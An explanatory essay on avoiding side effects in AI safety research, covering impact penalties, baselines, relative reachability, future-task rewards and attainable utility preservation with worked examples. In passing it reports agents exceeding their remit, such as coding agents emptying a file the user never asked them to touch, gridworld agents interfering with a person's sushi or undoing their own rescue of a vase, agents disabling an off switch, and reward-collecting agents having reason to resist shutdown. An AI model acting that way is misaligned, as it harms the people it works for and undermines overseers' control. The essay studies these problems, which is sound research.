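# Is avoiding side effects just caring about the people affected by them?

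## What is a side effect, and what is the dispute about?

In research on AI safety, a side effect is a change that an agent causes and that its task did not require. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a program. The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room and breaks a vase standing on the shortest path. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare this with an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is part of that task, since an omelette can't be made without doing so.

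Most people would agree that something went wrong with the vase, but it is harder to say what. Perhaps the problem is simply that the vase was whole and is now in pieces. Or perhaps the problem is that options were lost. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same room later, such as putting flowers in the vase. Or perhaps the problem is that someone minded. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) count side effects as negative when they impede the future wellbeing or agency of others.

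When a robot breaks an ordinary vase, the vase changes, options are lost, and somebody minds. Because all three happen together, the example looks easier than it is. In slightly different cases, only some of them happen. If the robot nudges the vase an inch to the left, the vase's position has changed, but no options are lost and probably nobody minds. If the robot smashes an heirloom and replaces it with an identical copy, the copy holds flowers just as well, but an owner who finds out has lost something. And if the owner had hoped for years that somebody would break the vase, the vase has changed and options are lost, but the only person affected is delighted.

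Definitions of a side effect tend to favour one side of the dispute, depending on whether they refer to what people want. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, described a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective, whatever anyone thinks of it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, which means someone must not want them. Their examples include a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles, and a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Krakovna's definition is more convenient here because it leaves open whether a given side effect is bad.

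The problem also appears in tests of real AI agents. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks such as writing a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same content again on a second run. In their example, the agent prevented the repeat by emptying the file it had copied from, which the user had never asked it to modify. The frontier agents they tested completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the specific harm that each task's test checks for. These rates don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which some weaker model had already caused the harm. They do show that an agent can be good at completing tasks and still cause harmful side effects.

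### Rewards, penalties and baselines

Most of the proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the agent does next, and it leads, with some probability, to a new state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, calculated by a rule the designer chooses. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state.

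Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward that arrives after $n$ steps counts $\gamma^n$ times its face value. The *value function* of a policy then gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

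Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the starting state, $r_0, r_1, \dots$ the successive rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over any randomness. The *optimal* value of a state is the highest value any policy could achieve from it. A *Q-value* is the value of a state when the agent takes a given action first.

Suppose the robot in the vase problem receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose also that the straight path, which breaks the vase, takes four steps and the detour takes six. The straight path then has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and the detour $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. A robot that maximises value takes the straight path and breaks the vase, because its reward does not depend on the vase's condition.

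An *impact penalty* is an attempt to put it there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wrote the penalised reward in their 2018 paper as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

which is to say: task reward, minus a weight, times a deviation from a baseline. The deviation $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a comparison state $s'$, the *baseline*, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that matters against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had used the same shape, $U = u - \mu R$, with $u$ for the AI's goal and $R$ for its impact.

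Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the robot pays the penalty once, on arrival, and that $d$ is 1 for a broken vase and 0 for a whole one. The straight path is now worth $0.66(1-\beta)$, so the detour is worth more once $\beta$ exceeds 0.19. But the weight can also be too large. If an omelette also earns a reward of 1, and broken eggs also count as a deviation of 1, then with any $\beta$ above 1 the agent does better by making nothing. With $\beta$ between 0.19 and 1, it takes the detour and makes the omelette. In real settings nobody knows where that range lies, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage in a single step.

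The designer must also choose a baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious candidate, penalizes the agent for every departure from it, which gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things too. This fault is known as *interference*. Most later work therefore compares the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the beginning (the *inaction baseline*) or had skipped only its latest action (the *stepwise inaction baseline*). Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. None of these baselines is automatically safe. As Lindner and colleagues note, a car whose driving system does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. In the room with the vase, nothing moves except the robot, so the vase is whole under every baseline and the dispute is entirely about $d$. Relative reachability bases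 $d$ on which states have become harder to reach, attainable utility preservation (AUP) bases it on the agent's own ability to achieve other goals, and some later penalties base it on losses to the people affected.

### The passage about externalities

Much of this work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. In one example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. A designer who is worried about the vase in advance can give the robot a negative reward for knocking it over. But the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such hazard. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption there for a tiny gain on its task.

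Amodei and colleagues then sketch five approaches. The first is to penalise "change to the environment", with no reference to people. Three others are to learn a penalty from experience over many tasks, to penalise the agent's potential for influence, and to make the agent uncertain about its own reward. Later authors often return to a passage on the remaining approach, which is multi-agent. There, Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects can be seen as a proxy for what we really care about, avoiding negative externalities, because "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Ideally, the agent would understand all the other agents, including humans, and take care not to harm their interests.

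An externality is an effect that someone's activity has on other people who had no say in it, and that the person responsible has no automatic reason to take into account. It is negative when it leaves them worse off, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing.

If the passage is right about what we really care about, we have no reason to avoid a side effect that touches nobody's interests, however much it changes. That is a strong claim, but the passage is only two sentences in a list of research ideas, and it can fairly be read as a remark rather than a worked-out theory. The quoted sentence covers only the case in which everyone is pleased, not one in which half the household loved the vase and the other half hated it. The word "agents" also leaves open whether the household's cat counts.

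In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding externalities. They thought practical systems with a rich enough model of other agents were still a long way off, but there was reason to expect the proxy to work in the meantime. Side effects tend to disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences, as when the vase is whole and in its place because people wanted it that way. And when surroundings are already fairly good by human standards, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

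### Three questions in one

So the same paper proposes to penalise change and says that what matters is people. These statements are consistent because they answer different questions. The claim about people concerns what makes a side effect bad, while the proposal to penalise change concerns what the penalty should compute. A third question, which is easy to overlook when discussing the other two, is how much information about people the computation needs.

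A designer who believes that breaking the vase is bad only because it will upset the owner can still write a penalty that never mentions the owner. For instance, $d$ could be the number of objects in the room whose condition differs from the baseline. The robot then goes round the vase, and the owner is content. Speed limits work in much the same way, since they exist to prevent injuries but are enforced by measuring speed. Lindner and colleagues defend impact penalties on these grounds. They argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the part of the reward that the designer failed to write down.

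The opposite combination is also possible. Someone might think that felling an ancient forest is bad in itself, whether or not anyone minds, and still want the penalty to depend on human approval because they think people recognise an ancient forest more reliably than any formula does. So even if "change" is a poor account of why side effects are bad, a penalty on change might still work well. If it did, that would not show that change is what makes side effects bad.

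The harder question is how well such a penalty can work without information about people. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. If the reaction with the least waste produces mostly poison, the penalty steers the AI towards that reaction. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, since a heavy weight only shuts the plant down. The formula has to distinguish the two kinds of waste by what they do to living things.

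In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) go further, arguing that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so "change" means nothing useful until someone has said which changes count. Counting only large objects doesn't solve the problem. They repeat an argument in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes humans care about. This also applies to the penalty on broken objects, because whoever decided to count vases and not air molecules was already using some knowledge of what people care about.

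A *stakeholder* is a being whose interests an action can advance or set back (people disagree about whether animals are included). A measure of impact is *stakeholder-relative* if its definition refers to effects on stakeholders' welfare or options, and *stakeholder-independent* if one can compute it without specifying who the stakeholders are. A measure is *value-agnostic* if it uses no information about what people want. A measure can be value-agnostic without being stakeholder-independent. For example, computing a penalty for locking people out of rooms requires information about whether there are people and which doors they can open, but not about what they would do inside.

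### Why leave people out of the formula?

The reason to look for a measure of side effects that does not mention people is that an AI may have learned human values wrongly. Armstrong and Levinstein begin with goals that look harmless but become dangerous in a very powerful system. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing the patient. The usual remedy is to add safety conditions to the goal, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a restriction that would limit the AI's impact even if its goal was simple or dangerous, so that a spam-filtering AI would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave the world alone.

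A household robot that has learned about people from homes where all the vases were plastic might conclude that nobody minds when a vase falls. If its side-effect penalty relies on that conclusion, the penalty for knocking over a porcelain vase is zero, so the robot's mistake also disables the safeguard. A penalty for breaking objects doesn't depend on what the robot believes people mind, so the robot would still avoid the vase. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make a related argument for AUP, that even if the designer has written down the wrong reward, an agent that keeps many options open will often preserve the ones needed for the right reward, without knowing what that reward is.

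On this argument, the penalty can be a cruder guide to what people want than the robot's learned values, as long as the two do not go wrong together. It therefore matters how information about people gets into the penalty, as well as how much. If a designer decides by hand that broken objects count, the penalty uses some knowledge of human preferences, but the robot's mistake about plastic vases does not affect it. A penalty based on the robot's own estimate of what people want could inherit that mistake.

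Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably not possible. She still saw the work as a minimal form of value alignment, because a general rule such as "have low impact" may be easier to capture than everything that people want. Even when such a crude rule works as intended, it can discourage beneficial effects. Lindner and colleagues observe that if the AI in the chemical plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

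## Can a penalty measure change without asking who cares?

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define low impact with almost no information about people. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. That only makes sense if there is some chance that the AI stays off, so they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. The AI can then estimate how the world would probably go with it on and with it off, and the penalty depends on the difference.

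At the level of atoms the two worlds always differ, so the comparison uses a long list of coarser variables. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect to need millions or even billions of them. If $V_w$ stands for one possible set of values for the whole list, $X$ for the AI being on and $\neg X$ for its being off, one version of the penalty is

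$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

One penalty measure uses a long list of variables that describe the world. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any set of values for those variables. A variable such as the rotation of Io can be on the list even if nobody cares about it. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on so long a list.

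The formula uses probabilities because an AI can also change things by accident. Suppose that on election day it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice over Bob. Alice wins as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think the breakfast should count as high impact, since many minor things could have swung such a close election. If the AI could not foresee the result, Alice's chances were about the same with the AI on or off, and the penalty is close to zero.

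Someone still has to choose the list. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on it, for example, because just running would then count as a large impact. In another version of the proposal, the penalty depends on how much switching on the AI matters for a large set of goals. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a set that covers more or less everything humans may care about, which would make the penalty depend on what people care about. They report no experiments with any version. Later researchers looked for measures that a program could compute exactly, at least in a very small simulated world.

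### Getting back to the start

A simple candidate is to check whether the agent can still get back to where it was. A robot that has moved a chair can move it back, but a robot that has smashed a vase usually can't restore it. To turn this into a number, Krakovna and colleagues in 2018 defined the *reachability* of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

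where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ if it follows the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor like the one for rewards. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, and each further step multiplies it by $\gamma_r$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot needs three steps to repair a broken vase. When the vase breaks, the reachability of the intact state falls from 1 to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If the robot can never repair it, the number of steps is infinite and the reachability is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ time makes no difference, and reachability is simply the probability that the agent can get there at all.

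The obvious penalty is then 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, which Krakovna and colleagues call *unreachability*. It is too coarse, because any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1. A robot that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as a robot that breaks a hundred. The problem is worse when the task requires something irreversible. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020, breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire receive the same penalty, since neither can be reversed. Once the robot has broken the eggs for its omelette, the penalty gives it no reason to be careful with anything else in the kitchen.

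### Counting the states lost

*Relative reachability* covers every state and not only the one the agent came from. For each state $y$, take its reachability from the baseline state $b$ and subtract its reachability from the actual state $x$. If the result is negative, replace it with zero. The penalty is the average over all $M$ states:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \max\left(R(b; y) - R(x; y),\, 0\right)$$

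Suppose a room has five states: the vase is whole on the table or the shelf, or broken on the floor, in the dustpan or in the bin. It starts on the table and would stay there if the robot did nothing. From there the robot can reach all five states, since it could break the vase. Once it has knocked the vase onto the floor, it can reach only the three states in which the vase is broken. Without discounting, the reachability of the two whole-vase states has fallen from 1 to 0 and that of the other three is unchanged, so the penalty is $2/5 = 0.4$.

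With a discount factor of 0.9, the number of steps also matters. Suppose each move from one place to the next takes one step, breaking the vase takes one step, and a repair, if possible, takes three steps and puts the vase back on the table.

| State | Reachability if the robot does nothing | After breaking, no repair possible | After breaking, repair possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, on the table | 1 | 0 | 0.729 |
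| Whole, on the shelf | 0.9 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Pieces on the floor | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pieces in the dustpan | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pieces in the bin | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The penalty is $(1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.38$ if no repair is possible and $(0.271 + 0.244)/5 \approx 0.10$ if the robot can repair the vase. Without discounting, the penalty for a vase that the robot can repair would be zero, however long the repair took.

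The table also shows why the formula replaces negative numbers with zero. Breaking the vase makes the three states with pieces easier to reach, and without that rule these gains would offset part of the loss. A related measure, *empowerment*, tracks how many states an agent can reliably bring about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment could stay the same if an agent destroyed one object and replaced it with another. Relative reachability would still register the loss, because the states involving the old object can no longer be reached.

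The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but less than one might expect. Krakovna and colleagues work through the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. By the same formula, the penalty for breaking both is 0.75. In general, each broken vase halves the number of states still within reach, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 1/2^k$. The penalty for ten vases is already above 0.999, so breaking ninety more adds almost nothing, and a robot that breaks a hundred vases gets only about twice the penalty of a robot that breaks one.

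Krakovna and colleagues mention that a designer could weight some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback, since people often care much more about some states. In their experiments, they weight every state equally, which is also a choice about what matters.

### One penalty, three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds of a few squares in which the agent moves one square at a time. Each agent learned over 10,000 attempts, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour on a scale where 1 is what the designer wanted and 0 is the bad behaviour that the world was built to reveal. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers used it to choose each penalty's weight $\beta$ from eight values between 0.1 and 300. So the results show how well each penalty can do when someone who knows the desired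 behaviour sets its weight.

In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it down into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. An agent without a penalty pushed the box into the corner, and so did every agent with the unreachability penalty. Even after pushing the box to the right, the agent ends up on the far side of it and can't restore the exact starting position, so unreachability is at its maximum either way. Agents with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box to the right under all three baselines, because pushing it into the corner puts many more states out of reach than pushing it to the right.

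The sushi world tests for interference. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, the agent pushed the sushi off and scored 0. The sushi was uneaten in the starting state, so the agent would have been penalized for the options lost once the person ate it. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway and the loss therefore carried no penalty.

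With unreachability as the measure and the starting state as the baseline, the agent correctly avoided interfering here, but DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says this was "arguably, for the wrong reason". The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state. It gets the maximum penalty in any case, and pushing the sushi off would not reduce it.

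In the third world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. With the starting state as the baseline, or with inaction for one step, the agent took the vase off and left it there. But with inaction from the start and discounting, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*: undoing the effects of one's own actions to get closer to the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. After saving it, the agent would need a few steps to break it, so states with a broken vase are slightly harder to reach. The penalty includes that loss until the vase breaks.

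For discounted relative reachability, the results were as follows.

| Baseline | Box | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pushes it to the right | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Inaction from the start | Pushes it to the right | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Inaction for one step | Pushes it to the right | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase |

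Without discounting, the agent whose baseline was inaction from the start did not put the vase back. Taking a vase off a belt doesn't permanently close off any options, so there was no penalty to undo. AUP, which compares how well the agent could pursue other goals, gave broadly similar results in these worlds.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried penalising gains in reachability as well as losses. This helped in another gridworld, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. But penalising gains can also discourage improvements. DeepMind Safety Research explains that saving the vase from the belt is itself a gain in reachability, so this penalty caused offsetting again, even without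 discounting.

In both the sushi world and the belt world, an object travels along a belt and is gone when it reaches the end, unless the agent takes it off. People want the sushi to reach the end but want the vase taken off before it does. This difference comes from the task reward, which the researchers designed to reward saving the vase but not the sushi. The penalty counts states with sushi and states with a whole vase in the same way. If the agent had some other task in the belt world, an inaction baseline would give it no reason to save the vase.

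### The open door

On these results, inaction for one step looks like the best baseline. Krakovna said on AXRP that she concluded this at the time, but she has since changed her mind because of delayed effects.

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing for one step. Comparing the state after each action with the state after one step of inaction therefore never detects the damage. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares the two futures. The vase breaks in the first future, while the agent is still holding it in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

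In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues showed that this isn't enough. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and leaving the door open adds no penalty. Krakovna added on AXRP that the agent would even receive a penalty for closing the door, since that departs from the new default. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the comparison is with a house where the door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close it.

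*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's username on LessWrong) gives an example with higher stakes. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but once it is moving, doing nothing takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake. The opposite problem can also arise. On a winding road, doing nothing for one step always leads to a crash, so Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

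People therefore sometimes want offsetting. They want the agent to close the door after opening it, but not to put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. The one-step baseline rules out both, and inaction from the start allows both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest allowing both and using the task reward to distinguish them. In the belt world, the agent received a single reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it were instead rewarded for every moment the vase was whole, it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

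Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore side effects that come after the task is complete. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and the agent earns rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps collecting rewards after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, raised another difficulty. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the people it saves go on to do many things they otherwise wouldn't have done, and a designer can hardly list all of these in the reward.

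Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase staying whole, and would be free to undo the rest, such as the open door. This works for the door and the belt, but probably not for another case discussed on AXRP, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution people want the agent to clean up. Both the electricity and the pollution follow from the finished plant, so a rule that protects everything that follows from the goal protects the pollution too. The difference is that people wanted the electricity, and Krakovna said that handling such cases might require some information about human preferences.

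Inaction from the start also makes less sense as a baseline the longer an agent has been running. After a year, the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent did nothing all year, and the two may have little in common. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change can do serious harm because other people may have made decisions based on it. If a robot built a wheelchair ramp last year and a neighbour has moved in because of it, the robot should not look for a chance to remove it. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan a stretch of actions and compare the result with doing nothing over the same stretch. It would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to undo what it did a year ago. Krakovna said on AXRP that she wasn't satisfied with any of the current baselines, and that there may not be an elegant answer.

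### Tasks that someone may set later

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to fit people's intuitions. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive something like it from their view that side effects matter because of later tasks. They assume that after the current task the agent will receive one more, which it does not know yet. Each possible task consists of reaching one particular state $g$, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent then receives an extra reward for being in a good position to start:

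$$\text{extra reward} = \beta\, D \sum_{g} P(g)\, R(x; g)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's present state, $P(g)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach $g$, and $R(x; g)$ is the discounted reachability of $g$, as before. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if the next task had a small chance of beginning at each step. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward for every task that needs it intact.

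In this form, the reward causes interference. An agent that might have to do something with the sushi tomorrow has a reason to keep it away from the person who wants to eat it today. An agent that has been given no task should have no reason to take someone's food, and Krakovna and colleagues use this idea to define interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed and only the extra reward left, it could do better than by following its baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing.

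To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one receives its reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, then in a deterministic environment, where every action has just one possible outcome, the value of the task is

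$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')} = \min\left(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

If the person eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, the imaginary agent can never complete a sushi task. Then $n'$ is infinite and the task is worth nothing, even if the real agent has saved the sushi. For the vase that takes three steps to repair, $n'$ is 0 and $n$ is 3, so the value is 0.729 instead of 1. The difference of 0.271 equals the relative reachability penalty for that state. This holds for every state, because $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$ is equal to $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect $\gamma^{n'}$, so in deterministic environments the two methods give the agent the same incentives if they use the same baseline.

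Krakovna and colleagues also prove that in deterministic environments the new version never creates an incentive to interfere. The larger of $n$ and $n'$ can't be smaller than $n'$, so no policy can earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does.

The proof does not extend to random environments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen if the person comes, and leave the vase intact if nobody does. Comparing the outcome with the average of the two cases does not capture this. The agent would need to know which case would occur, and Krakovna and colleagues can arrange that only in a simulation, by fixing the random numbers in advance.

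In gridworlds, the exact future-task method with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects. The hardest test was a puzzle in which the agent has to collect coins and can reach them faster by pushing the boxes in its way into places where they get stuck. Collected coins disappear, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does with the boxes. Agents rewarded for reversibility got every box stuck, just like agents with no extra reward. The future-task agent went around the boxes when there were two, but with three, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximation with a small neural network left about one box stuck per attempt instead of all three. In the sushi world, the approximation interfered 0.05 times per attempt when it used the baseline and 0.64 times when it didn't.

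### Whose tasks?

The derivation's reason for the penalty depends on people. Krakovna said on AXRP that in a throwaway environment, where nobody would ever set another task, it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken. So the person who may have a use for the vase later is a stakeholder.

The argument for the penalty depends on that person, but the formula doesn't include them, so the penalty is still stakeholder-independent. The formula treats every state as equally likely to be the goal, so a task that needs the vase in pieces counts as much as one that needs it full of flowers. Given a list of states and a baseline policy, a program can compute the penalty without information about whether anyone lives in the house.

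The list of states is harder to draw up without people in mind. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the agent could never return to an earlier state. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, or a robot could paint a green vase red without being penalised. She hoped that an agent would learn suitable categories by training on household tasks, but she had not tried it.

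Because the formula treats all goals alike, it also protects more than the argument behind it can justify. A lodger might own a vase, like looking at it and never give the robot an order. No future task involves this vase, but the robot still goes around it because states with the vase intact are on the list. The robot would take the same care in an empty house due for demolition in the morning.

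Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future work could learn the probabilities of the tasks from human feedback. The robot could then stop going around vases in the condemned house. But if all the feedback came from the owner of the other house, who has no plans for the lodger's vase, the robot might stop going around that one as well.

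## Does an agent that preserves its own options protect other people?

The lodger's vase is safe only because states with the vase intact are on a list. Alex Turner, first author of the AUP paper, thinks a list of states is the wrong place to start. In a series of illustrated essays from 2019 and 2020, Turner asks why some events feel like a big deal and others don't, and concludes that an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want.

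Turner imagines robots called Pebblehoarders, who value collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into blocks of obsidian, which are worthless to them, it would be a disaster for the Pebblehoarders, but most humans wouldn't care. News that people on a distant planet were being tortured would horrify us, but a Pebblehoarder wouldn't care. Both events have what Turner calls *value impact*, meaning impact that matters to agents with particular goals. An asteroid hitting the Earth would matter to a Pebblehoarder standing nearby as well as to us, because it can't collect pebbles once it is dead. Turner calls this *objective impact*, which matters to agents with almost any goal.

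An objective impact needn't matter to agents everywhere. A Pebblehoarder on its own planet loses nothing when the asteroid hits ours. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to late commuters and to hardly anyone else. Impact also depends on what people expected. If we had all grown up believing that the sun was about to explode, we would be overjoyed to learn that it wasn't. Since we never believed that, the same fact has no impact on us. Many events combine objective impact with impact that depends on a particular agent's goals. A promotion matters partly because the person wanted the new job, and partly because the extra money is useful for almost anything.

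### The stars nobody can reach

Turner concludes that impact happens to agents and not to the world itself. Losing your keys can ruin your day, even though it is a tiny physical change. The main argument is a thought experiment about a gigantic physical change, in which something jumbles up stars that are forever inaccessible to us. A penalty based on a long list of physical variables, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, could count this as an enormous impact if the list included those stars. Yet it makes no difference to what anyone can do, and Turner expects most people to feel that it is no big deal.

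Turner also asks why we want to preserve objects at all. If we ask why the robot should keep the vase whole, the answer will be about what the vase means to somebody. If we then ask why it matters whether people can get what they want, there seems to be no further reason to give.

This argument is about how people judge impact, and most of the evidence for it comes from introspection. Turner admits that some of the conclusions may hold only for people who think in similar ways. The stars example shows that a huge change can leave us unmoved when it affects nobody's options, but such a change might still be wrong, because people may have moral reasons against it that they don't feel as impact.

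Turner's objective impact is also less closely tied to actual stakeholders than it first appears, because the agents who lose something don't have to exist. According to Turner, breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank is empty. Breaking a tank that nobody will ever use can still count as a loss, much as relative reachability counts states that nobody will ever want.

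### From the theory to a formula

Attainable utility preservation turns part of this theory into a penalty. The designer supplies some *auxiliary goals*, each in the form of a reward function. They need not have anything to do with the agent's task. For each goal $i$, the optimal Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the agent's attainable utility for that goal if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty that Turner and colleagues defined in 2019 is

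$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

and the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the weight, which earlier formulas wrote as $\beta$ or $\mu$.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, watching the street from the window and arranging flowers. If it does nothing, its attainable utilities are 10 and 6. If it knocks over its vase, it can still get to the window, but it has only a jam jar for the flowers.

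| Action | Window | Flowers | Penalty | Divided by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the vase | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fetch a better vase | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Swap the vase for a telescope | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |

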